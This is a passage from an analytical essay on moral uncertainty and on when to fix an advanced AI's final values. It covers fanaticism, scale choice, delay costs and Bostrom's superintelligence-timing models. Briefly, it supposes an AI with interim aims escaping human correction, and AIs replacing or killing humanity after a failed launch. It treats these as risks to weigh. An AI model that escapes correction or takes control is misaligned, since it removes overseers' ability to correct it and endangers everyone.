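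They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5 percent chance of eutopia (a future nearly as good as the best feasible one), a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia score the same as the best and worst feasible futures, the table gives these averages:

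| Scale | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

On the equal-distance scale, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, entirely because of the view with no lower limit. On the pairwise scale, it is about ten times as good as the safety-focused option, because reaching the best future now matters so much on the unbounded view. With equal variances, the safety-focused option is slightly better.

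Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scales fixed by the best or worst feasible future, because these scales depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On such a scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in choices whose effects had not changed.

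They find the other two methods more plausible. Under both, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. They also mention the objection that an unbounded view has even more at stake in possible worlds where people could create vastly more value than in ours, so perhaps it should have little influence in our world. They draw no strong conclusion about which scale is right.

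MacAskill and Moorhouse's result applies to deferring only under particular assumptions about what waiting would do, because neither of the options they compared corresponds to waiting or committing. On the equal-distance scale, an extra 1 in 3,334 chance of dystopia outweighs the certainty of getting the best future (eutopia) instead of extinction. On the pairwise scale, each percentage point added to the chance of dystopia outweighs only about two points added to the chance of eutopia. If deferring makes both extremes more likely, whether to defer can therefore depend on which scale is used.

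In an example with invented probabilities, a developer could commit an AI to familiar, modest values that would certainly produce common-sense utopia. Deferring would give a 30 percent chance of the best future, a 69 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 1 percent chance of dystopia, perhaps because a tyrant might seize control in the meantime. Committing is better on the equal-distance scale, where it is worth 0.53 and deferring −33, but deferring is better on the pairwise scale, where it is worth 934 and committing 0.87. If committing were the riskier choice, perhaps because the familiar values hid a moral catastrophe, each scale could favour the other option. If deferring made the best future more likely and dystopia less likely, without changing the risk of extinction, it would be better on all three views and the choice of scale would not matter.

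The choice of scale also affects the value of learning more less than it affects which option to choose. If a person facing the original two options could first find out which of the three views was true, they would choose the upside-focused option on the unbounded view and the safety-focused option on the others. Finding out first would raise the expected score by about 35 percent on the equal-distance scale and 20 percent on the pairwise one. As in the example with k = 10, however, these figures assume an infallible answer.

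### When a tiny credence decides everything

Under MEC, a theory with a tiny credence can determine every choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. This problem is called fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are home. The robot's designers give utilitarianism a credence of 0.99 and a duty-based theory 0.01.

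| Room | Utilitarianism | Duty-based theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because the duty-based theory uses values in the thousands. Szabo and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any initial set of theories and options, and any credence, however small, someone could add theories with no more than that total credence that would determine the ranking of the options by themselves.

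Fanaticism can lead to endless caution about fixing an AI's values. Suppose the developer also has a credence of 0.001 in an invented theory on which fixing the values that will govern everyone who ever lives is monstrous and scores −100,000. Committing to A is then worth about 60 − 100 = −40, so leaving the values open forever is better, even if that scores zero on every theory. Later deciders would presumably still have some credence in this theory, so they would never commit either.

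It can just as easily lead to immediate commitment. If the developer has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which any delay is a loss of 100,000 points, the value of waiting falls from 80 to about −20, and the developer should commit to A today. If the developer has some credence in both theories, the choice depends on comparing two tiny credences. Nobody can estimate credences in such theories to within 0.0002, but a difference of that size is worth 20 points, as much as the whole gain from waiting in the original example.

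A theory that rates one value set extremely highly can also make inquiry useless. If the developer's credence in T2 were only 0.001 but k were 10,000, B would be worth 1,000 and A about 100. The inquiry would have to be right more than 91 percent of the time to affect the choice, or more than 99.9 percent of the time if k were a million.

Infinite stakes are a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lies. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is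 undefined, which they admit "simply breaks MEC".

Baker (2024) notes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that mathematicians have number systems in which sums that include infinite values are defined. Even in those systems, however, a theory with infinite stakes would outweigh every finite consideration if it were given any ordinary credence.

### Proposed remedies

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that people should have zero or infinitesimal credence in fanatical theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that zero credence means being sure that no evidence could ever change one's mind, and that we can easily imagine evidence that should. For example, all of one's intellectual peers might conclude, after long reflection, that lying is always wrong.

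Their own main reply is that fanaticism also arises with uncertainty about facts, such as whether going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife. They expect whatever solves it there to solve it for ethics. Baker doubts this and considers what happens to the usual solutions when the uncertainty is moral:

- **Limiting how much can be at stake.** This works only if every theory the developer takes seriously has such a limit. On total utilitarianism, each extra happy person adds as much value as the last, so any credence in that theory lets the problem back in.
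- **Ignoring very small probabilities.** A person who did this would treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as simply a free penny. Risk-averse rules that merely reduce the weight of small probabilities are still fanatical when the stakes are high enough.
- **Setting aside theories known to be false.** People may know that a mugger who promises them astronomical rewards is lying. They don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Absolute prohibitions on certain acts might be correct, and so might the view that effects on the far future outweigh everything else.

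Another approach is to pass the scores through a function that levels off. Baker uses U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to x for small scores and never exceeds 100. In one example, a moderate theory with credence 0.99999 gives two options scores of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. Under MEC, the second option wins by about 15 to 10. With the function applied, the first option wins by 9.97 to about 5.

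But the function also removes differences that should count. Suppose a person has credence 0.49 in a theory on which one option is 100,000 points better, and 0.51 in a theory on which the other is 10,000 points better. The function turns both advantages into 100, so under the function the person should choose the second option, even though its advantage was a tenth as large. Someone unsure whether to use the function faces the original problem again, since far more seems to be at stake if MEC is right.

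Normalizing theories to equal influence also avoids fanaticism, but Baker objects that it ignores the stakes. If a person is evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that recommends taking it easy, normalization gives Dudeism's case for going bowling as much weight as Singer's case for saving lives.

Szabo and colleagues propose two rules borrowed from statistics. The trimmed mean averages each option's scores, weighted by credence, after dropping the theories that score it highest and lowest, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. The second rule ranks options by their median score, also weighted by credence. The trimmed mean prevents theories with less than the chosen share of credence from dominating the result, and the median prevents any minority from doing so. Under both rules, the robot goes left. The drawback of the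 median is that a theory with more than half of the credence always determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the other theories.

A good remedy should restrain theories that the developer barely believes without silencing those the developer takes seriously. The example can test for this. If T2 keeps its credence of 0.4 but k is 1,000, the rules give very different advice:

| Rule | Committing to A | Committing to B | Waiting, r = 0.8 | Recommendation |
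|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 60 | 40,000 | 32,048 | Commit to B |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 60 | 40,000 | 32,048 | Commit to B |
| Levelling-off function | 45.7 | 40 | 68.6 | Wait |
| Normalization by range | 60 | 40 | 80 | Wait |
| Median | 100 | 0 | 80 | Commit to A |

The trimmed mean does best. It leaves T2's influence intact but would remove a theory with a credence of 0.001. Its weakness is the cutoff, because a theory with a credence of 0.09 could lose all its influence on an option while one with 0.11 kept it. The median, like My Favourite Theory, favors committing to A at once. The levelling-off function and normalization both favor waiting, but only because they discard the information that far more is at stake on T2. A developer who adopted either because it favors waiting would be assuming away the main argument for committing to B.

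Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls fanaticism and sensitivity to stakes two sides of the same coin, and proposes taking the numbers from somewhere else. Instead of asking how highly a theory rates an option, people should ask how much they would want the option if the theory were true:

ED(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × d(A | Tᵢ is true)

Here ED is expected desirability and d is the strength of the person's desire. Few people would want something a billion times more just because a theory rated it a billion times better, so a fanatical theory would rarely dominate the calculation. These desires also share a scale, since they all belong to one person.

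In the example, k would become a fact about the developer's psychology, which makes it easier to find but less suitable for deciding everyone's future. One developer could have k at 1 and another, with the same credences, could have k at 8, so the first should wait and the second should commit to B. A developer's desires may also include self-interest, which Makins accepts because the rule is about pursuing one's own aims effectively. A developer who would lose money under B could give T2 less weight for that reason alone.

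MacAskill and colleagues also suggest using doubt about the scale itself. Doug can give some credence to a version of utilitarianism on which saving a life matters infinitely more than he had assumed, enough to weigh against the ban on lying. If his credence in this version is at least 1/99 of his credence in the ban, then under MEC he should lie. This is the right answer, but it depends on setting one extreme theory against another, and it is hard to see how Doug could estimate the ratio.

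One could also accept fanaticism. Baker points out that research into high-stakes theories would then become a top priority, leading people out of philosophy and into "comparative religion and mysticism". But the more extreme a theory is, the more reliable this research would have to be before a negative result could let an AI's developer set the theory aside, so the prospect of such research may not justify a long wait.

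### Whether an unknown scale is a reason to wait

Since nobody knows the right value of k, a developer might wait in the hope that people deciding later will find it. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4, and that an inquiry would reveal which, but not whether T1 or T2 is true. The average k is 2.25, so committing to B today is worth 40 × 2.25 = 90 points, compared with 60 for A. After the inquiry, the developer would choose A for 60 points if k were 0.5, and B for 160 if k were 4. The average is 110, which is 20 more than committing to B today.

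This calculation holds the value of a T1 point fixed. If we fix the value of a T2 point instead, B always scores 100 on T2, and A scores 200 or 25 on T1.

| Fixed unit | A today | B today | After learning k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One T1 point | 60 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| One T2 point | 67.5 | 40 | 80 | 12.5 |

Learning k has value on either scale, but changing the scale switches the best commitment today from B to A. The two gains are also in different units, so they don't determine how bad a delay would have to be to outweigh the benefit of learning k.

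This is a moral version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and a person picks one at random. The other envelope is equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times the one they hold. But after switching, they could use the same reasoning to switch back. The mistake is to treat the amount in their envelope as a fixed unit, when that amount is smaller if the other envelope contains double than if it contains half. Ackermans (2025) lists disregarding uncertainty about a unit of measurement as one of three errors behind such arguments.

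In *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a person who can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. The person gives equal probability to the view that every individual counts equally and the view that individuals count in proportion to brain size, with an elephant's brain taken to be a quarter the size of a human's. Measured in human units, helping the elephants is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much as helping the human. In elephant units, helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the elephants.

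Tomasik thinks the money problem has a solution, because dollars provide a common unit, but the moral problem doesn't. The same reversal affects questions that matter greatly for an AI's values. In another of his examples, a man named Jim has a happy childhood and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. On traditional utilitarianism, his happiness outweighs his suffering by ten to one, while on a view that gives more weight to suffering, the suffering outweighs the happiness by the same ratio. For someone evenly split between the two views, the average value of Jim's life is −40.5 if the views agree on the value of his happiness, and +4.05 if they agree on how bad his suffering was.

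Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains why learning a ratio may not be enough. Suppose an oracle reveals that one charity does ten times as much good as another, when a donor had thought it was five times. The donor could think better of the first charity, worse of the second, or some of both. Similarly, a developer who learns that k is 4 doesn't know whether more is at stake on T2 than they had thought, or less on T1. The developer can still choose between A and B, but can't work out in advance how much learning k would be worth.

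The argument from an unknown scale is therefore circular in many cases. It uses MEC to put a value on finding the scale, and MEC needs a scale to do that. The order of research could even determine the answer. A developer who studied T1 first, and so became confident about its stakes, would lean toward B, while one who studied T2 first would lean toward A.

Waiting to learn k can still make sense when theories share a scale, because k is then an ordinary unknown quantity. Shiller argues that people know how bad their own pain feels regardless of which theory of animal minds is true, so they can hold human welfare fixed and treat only the animals' welfare as uncertain. He thinks moral theories can sometimes share a scale in the same way if they are similar enough.

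It is less clear that an inquiry could find k without an anchor. On the absolute scale that MacAskill and colleagues defend, every theory has amplifications, which differ from it only in having higher stakes. Baker observes that a theory and its amplifications offer the same explanations and are equally simple, so people have little besides raw intuition for choosing between them. People might therefore spend a century getting much better at judging between T1 and T2 and still learn almost nothing about k.

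A developer doesn't always need to average over scales. If k is either 0.5 or 4, waiting for the original inquiry into T1 and T2 is worth 64 or 176 respectively, compared with 60 or 160 for the best commitments. Waiting is better in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how likely each value of k is.

The same is true for any set of values between 0.375 and 6, but the developer must be willing to rule out everything outside that range, including the extreme amplifications that Baker thinks nobody knows to be false. A more reliable inquiry widens the range. If the inquiry were infallible and involved no loss, the scale would be irrelevant, because waiting would be at least as good as either commitment according to both theories.

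## Moral theories that count delay as a loss

Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that waiting itself loses no value, which is false under many moral theories. While people deliberate about an AI's values, other people die, animals suffer on farms, and stars burn fuel that a later civilization could have used. But some of these losses come only from delaying the AI, not from deferring the choice of its values.

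### A penalty for delay

Suppose, in the invented example, that waiting destroys a share d of everything the future could be worth on T1, and costs nothing on T2. The inquiry is right 80 percent of the time, and a point counts the same on both theories. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 80 × (1 − d) + 0.4 × 80 = 80 − 48d

Committing to value set A is worth 60, so the developer should wait if d is below 20/48, or about 0.417. If only T2 counts delay as a loss, waiting is worth 80 − 32d, and the developer should wait if d is below 0.625. If both theories count delay as a loss, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − d), and the limit on d falls to 0.25.

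| Reliability r | Largest d if only T1 loses value | Largest d if only T2 does | Largest d if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 0.8 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

Exceeding the limit has different consequences for the two theories. If T1 loses more than 0.417 of its value to delay, the developer does worse by waiting than by committing to A. If T2 loses more than 0.625, A becomes the better choice even after a verdict for T2. The developer could still choose A after waiting and get 60, so waiting would be pointless but harmless unless whoever decided later had to follow the verdict.

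How large d is depends on the theory, and the estimates differ by a factor of tens of millions.

### Astronomical waste

Total utilitarianism seems at first to make any delay a catastrophe. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could, a loss he called astronomical waste. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Each could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second by Bostrom's rounding. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is over ten trillion lives per second.

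Yet Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, because cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. To see how both claims can be true, let v be the value that a settled supercluster would produce each year, and L the number of years it would last. A delay of t years loses v × t. Reducing the risk of extinction by Δp gains Δp × v × L. Safety is therefore the better choice whenever

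t < Δp × L

The value per year appears on both sides and cancels, so the 10²⁹ lives make no difference to the comparison. The result depends instead on how long galaxies last, which is billions of years. If L is one billion years, one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years of delay.

On this view, each year of delay destroys at most about a billionth of what is at stake. Even a million years of reflection would give a d of only about 0.001. If T1 were total utilitarianism, that wait would lower the value of deferring from 80 to 79.95.

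The same arithmetic counts against waiting if the wait is dangerous. One extra percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as 10 million years of safe delay, so a total utilitarian should worry about the dangers of the wait and very little about its length.

The argument also assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy most of the future's value. Some utilitarians reply that AIs that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilization. The people who died would still lose everything, but a strict total utilitarian would then have less to gain from caution. How much less depends on whether those AIs could feel anything and what they valued, and people might want more time to study both questions.

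Unlike most losses from delay, the loss from populating the galaxies later comes partly from leaving the AI's final values open. An AI with interim aims could cure diseases, but it could not fill the galaxies with the best possible lives before anyone had decided which lives are best. It could at most gather resources for later use.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters. The deaths of people alive today therefore carry great weight, while the prospect of 10³⁸ extra people carries none. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people should launch superintelligence if they care only about those already alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison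 to Russian roulette.

His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

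(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent, and very few estimates of the danger are that high. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a 2026 essay for TIME, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives about 5 percent as a typical median forecast for human extinction. Either figure would justify an immediate launch in this model.

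The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, and Irving's estimate would exceed it. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to 67 percent.

### Why the best delays are short

A choice between now and never leaves out the option that most advocates of caution favor, which is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom's second model adds it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate s as safety research advances. If people launch after t years, their expected remaining years of life are

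E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)) / m₁

The first term covers the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400. Expected life is longest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

or immediately, if the risk is already lower than that.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile in the first year, because it cuts the risk by 5 points while about 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. But each further year of research reduces the risk by less, and the deaths continue at the same rate. By the formula, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone would still be about 19 percent.

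Faster research shortens the best delay, because the danger soon becomes small. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, the best delay would be 3.9 years. Very slow research can also shorten the delay, because waiting achieves so little. If research removed only 1 percent of the risk each year, an immediate launch would be best under the model at any risk below 69 percent. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

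Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People in the refined version care somewhat less about later years, expect life to be twice as good after a successful launch, and value each extra year less the more years they already have. These are some of the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives under those assumptions:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
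|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years, but by the paper's analysis a developer who thought the risk was 80 percent and falling slowly should still wait for decades.

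Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after an AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The most productive period might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly quick progress. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results instead of fixing a date in advance.

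In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, waiting remains worthwhile until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background risk of catastrophe. A person-affecting view also counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5 percent a year, so waiting stops being worthwhile much sooner.

### How impatience can shorten or lengthen the wait

Some people have a pure time preference, which means that they care less about what happens later simply because it is later. One might expect this to favor an early launch, but it can do either. The effect depends on how good life would be after the launch. Applying Bostrom's formulas to the case above, with an initial risk of 50 percent and a tenth of the remaining risk removed each year, gives these best delays in years:

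| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

If life would be no better after the launch, success would only add centuries of life far in the future. An impatient person gives those centuries little weight but still minds dying in a failed launch next year, so they prefer to wait. If life would be ten times as good after the launch, each year of delay also replaces a wonderful year with an ordinary one. An impatient person minds that loss more than a patient person does, so they prefer to launch sooner.

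Existential risk may make people less patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher existential risk leads people to discount the future more and invest less in reducing the risk. They discount the future more because they might not live to see it, a reason Bostrom counts separately from pure time preference.

### Priority for the worse off

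Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, favors an earlier launch than the models above, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and many of them would not live to see a safer one.

This conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. If people are worse off when they have few years left, prioritarians should give extra weight to the old, who gain from speed. If people are worse off when they have lived only a few years so far, the extra weight should go to the young, who have time to wait. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let one of them live to 50, and he thinks the younger child has no stronger claim to it. He finds total lifespan a more plausible measure. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest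 total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This measure therefore also favors speed.

On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This view would justify much longer delays, since a launch would offer the old little and put the normal lifespans of the young at risk. Bostrom suspects that people find it attractive because old age today often brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Even so, a prioritarian who thinks everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan before anyone gets a thousand years could reasonably reject his conclusion.

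### What an AI with interim aims changes

All these models have a single launch date. Before it, people die at today's rate, and after it they get all the benefits of superintelligence. The models therefore don't separate delaying an AI from deferring the choice of its final values. An AI that people could still correct might develop the medicine that lets them live 1,400 years while its final values were still undecided.

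Bostrom considers a case in which people expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as during a 9.5-year wait at today's rate (5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5). He accepts that such a medical breakthrough could justify postponing a full launch for decades, especially for people who discount the future only slightly.

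Bostrom, however, doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Giving a very powerful AI interim aims also amounts to a kind of launch. If the AI could escape correction, people would face much of the danger that the delay was supposed to reduce.

When person-affecting views favor haste, they do so because it brings medicine and other benefits sooner. Bostrom's calculation does not require anyone to fix the AI's values permanently, so a developer could accept his whole argument for an early launch and still postpone that choice.

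Bostrom does not recommend a policy, but he warns that badly designed pauses could move AI development to less careful countries or become permanent bans. Most of these warnings are about halting AI development, although any regime strong enough to stop others from committing an AI to final values could cause similar problems.

### Objections to the surgery argument

Critics object both to the moral view and to how Bostrom applies it. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argues that the paper combines a person-affecting view with a very thin account of what is good for people. Actual people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Kulveit adds that the surgery comparison obscures who is deciding, because in the paper a utilitarian planner does the calculation instead of the patient.

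Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. It may be one component of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". In a moral parliament, delegates representing different moral theories vote or bargain over what to do. He thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies before combining them. He also says the paper considers people's concern for others. Concern for their children gives people a reason to wait, but concern for their elderly parents gives them a reason to hurry, and he expects the two to roughly cancel. As for the planner, he says his analysis could inform whoever makes the decision.

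The first reply is a good one for anyone morally uncertain. But it means that a 97 percent threshold is advice from one theory, and is little guide to what to do until someone has weighed that theory against the others. The reply about parents and children is weaker because it leaves out people not yet born. Many people alive today care about future generations, and even a little such concern makes a large difference. In the case above, with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay was 9.4 years. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations, they could wait 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent.

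Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, which would probably have ended humanity long ago. Bostrom answers that real governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He points out that they spend far more on amenities for people today than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. The commenter agrees that governments care less about future people but says this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

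The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom's disclaimers make matters worse. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, promoting the bold claim that people should hurry and retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that a certain moral view implies they should. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

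A majority could vote for the gamble, but the objection about consent also applies to the choice of final values, where it supports deferral. People can still change course after using a correctable AI to cure a disease, but they lose that freedom once they fix the values that will govern their descendants.

Averaging lifespans has a further problem. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. As one reader noticed, the simple model would then approve of a launch that was certain to kill almost everyone. If 96 percent of people died and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, more than the 40 years expected without a launch. Few defenders of person-affecting views would accept such a launch, since 96 percent of people would be far worse off. The problem comes from adding up life-years without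 regard to who gets them, and a person-affecting view that gave each person a claim against being killed would avoid it.

Philosophers also disagree about how much credence person-affecting views deserve. The best-known difficulty for these views is the non-identity problem. If a couple can have either a child with a barely good life or a different child with a wonderful one, neither choice makes any particular child worse off, so it seems the couple may choose either. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict, while others have proposed wider person-affecting views that avoid it. The paper develops the problem into a new objection to both kinds of view.

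This dispute matters for the choice of an AI's final values because those values would influence which people ever exist. On a narrow person-affecting view, people in a mediocre far future could not complain that the developer had chosen badly if they would not have existed otherwise. A better choice of values therefore matters little on this view, except for its effect on people alive today, who might live long enough to be affected. On a wide view, the mediocre future can count as a real loss, which strengthens the case for waiting.

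### Present suffering and ongoing wrongs

Some moral views treat present suffering as especially urgent. Animals experience much of this suffering, and an AI with interim aims might not reduce it. People would set those aims, and if most of them cared little about animals, the AI might make factory farming cheaper. The developer would then in practice be applying the prevailing view of animals, even if they described this as leaving the question open.

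Even so, developers could address this through the AI's interim aims, without deciding what it should value forever. They could instruct a correctable AI to make good substitutes for meat and eggs, or refuse to let it design harsher farms. If hens turned out not to matter, people could withdraw the instruction and would have lost little. People who put preventing severe suffering first also worry about what those in charge might do during the delay.

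Duties to stop ongoing wrongs are different, because they need not depend on how much value a delay destroys. An abolitionist in 1800 would not have accepted a century of further inquiry just because slavery would take up only a tiny part of human history. To represent such a duty, suppose T1 deducts 2 points for every year the wrong continues, whatever else happens. Waiting t years is then worth 80 − 0.6 × 2 × t, and the developer should commit to A if the inquiry would take more than about 17 years.

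That calculation holds only if committing to final values would end the wrong and nothing else would. This is seldom true. Slavery, for example, ended through laws and wars that left most moral questions open. Most duties also concern a person's own actions. A developer can refuse to take part in a wrong, and build that refusal into an AI's interim aims, while remaining unsure about the best long-run future. Duties can also favor waiting, since someone who thinks it wrong to impose a grave risk on others without their consent has a reason not to commit humanity to one set of values today.

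### How long each view would wait

Pure time preference is harder to satisfy with interim aims. Someone who discounts the future at 3 percent a year thinks the right final values are worth less the later they take effect, whatever the AI does in the meantime. If both theories in the invented example discounted at this rate, waiting t years would be worth 80 × e^(−0.03t), which falls to 60 after about 9.6 years.

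But a person who discounts future benefits at 3 percent a year should also care much less about which values an AI ends up with. At that rate, a benefit a century from now counts for about 5 percent of its full value. Lock-in is frightening mainly because of its effects over thousands or millions of years, and those would count for almost nothing. Most of the remaining value lies in the next few decades, when good interim aims could provide much of the benefit. An AI's final values therefore matter much less under a theory with a strong time preference than under one that doesn't discount, so on a common scale the first theory should have little influence over when to choose them.

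The yearly loss under each theory determines how long the developer could wait. In this table, only T1, which has a credence of 0.6, counts delay as a loss. The inquiry is still right 80 percent of the time, so the developer should stop waiting when d reaches 0.417.

| What T1 counts as the loss from delay | Share lost each year | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| Possible future lives, without discounting | About a billionth | Over 400 million years |
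| Existing people, dying at today's rate | 2.5% | 22 years |
| Existing people, once medicine has cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 | 0.07% | 755 years |
| All future value, discounted at 3% | 3% | 18 years |

The second and third rows assume that people benefit from the right final values only if they live to see them. The difference between 22 and 755 years is due entirely to what the AI does during the wait. A developer with this person-affecting view needs a quick inquiry if it delays the AI, but can accept one lasting several centuries if it puts a correctable AI to work on medicine in the meantime.

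The AI might also speed up moral inquiry. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) suggests that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. If that is right, delaying the AI also delays the moral information people are waiting for, while deferring only the choice of its final values does not.

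These limits would matter only if people stopped waiting when they reached them, and a certain kind of impatience can prevent that. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water every time. People who are much more averse to a loss today than to the same loss next year may likewise postpone a launch again and again. Even if nobody changes their mind, the decision will keep being postponed if each new group in charge is young and healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of safety. Competition would probably force a decision eventually, but a body with sole control over the timing would have no rival to hurry it.

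## Whether those who decide later will decide better

A developer who postpones choosing an AI's final values leaves the choice to other people, or to whoever runs the organization later. The argument for postponing assumes that these people will be able to act on what moral inquiry has found by then, and that they will want to.

Let p be the probability that the choice stays with people who are able and willing to make it well. In the invented example, an inquiry that is right 80 percent of the time makes waiting worth 80 points. If the future is worth nothing when anyone else makes the choice, waiting is worth 80p. Committing to value set A is worth 60, so waiting is better only if p is above 0.75. If ability and willingness are independent and equally likely, the probability of each must exceed about 0.87.

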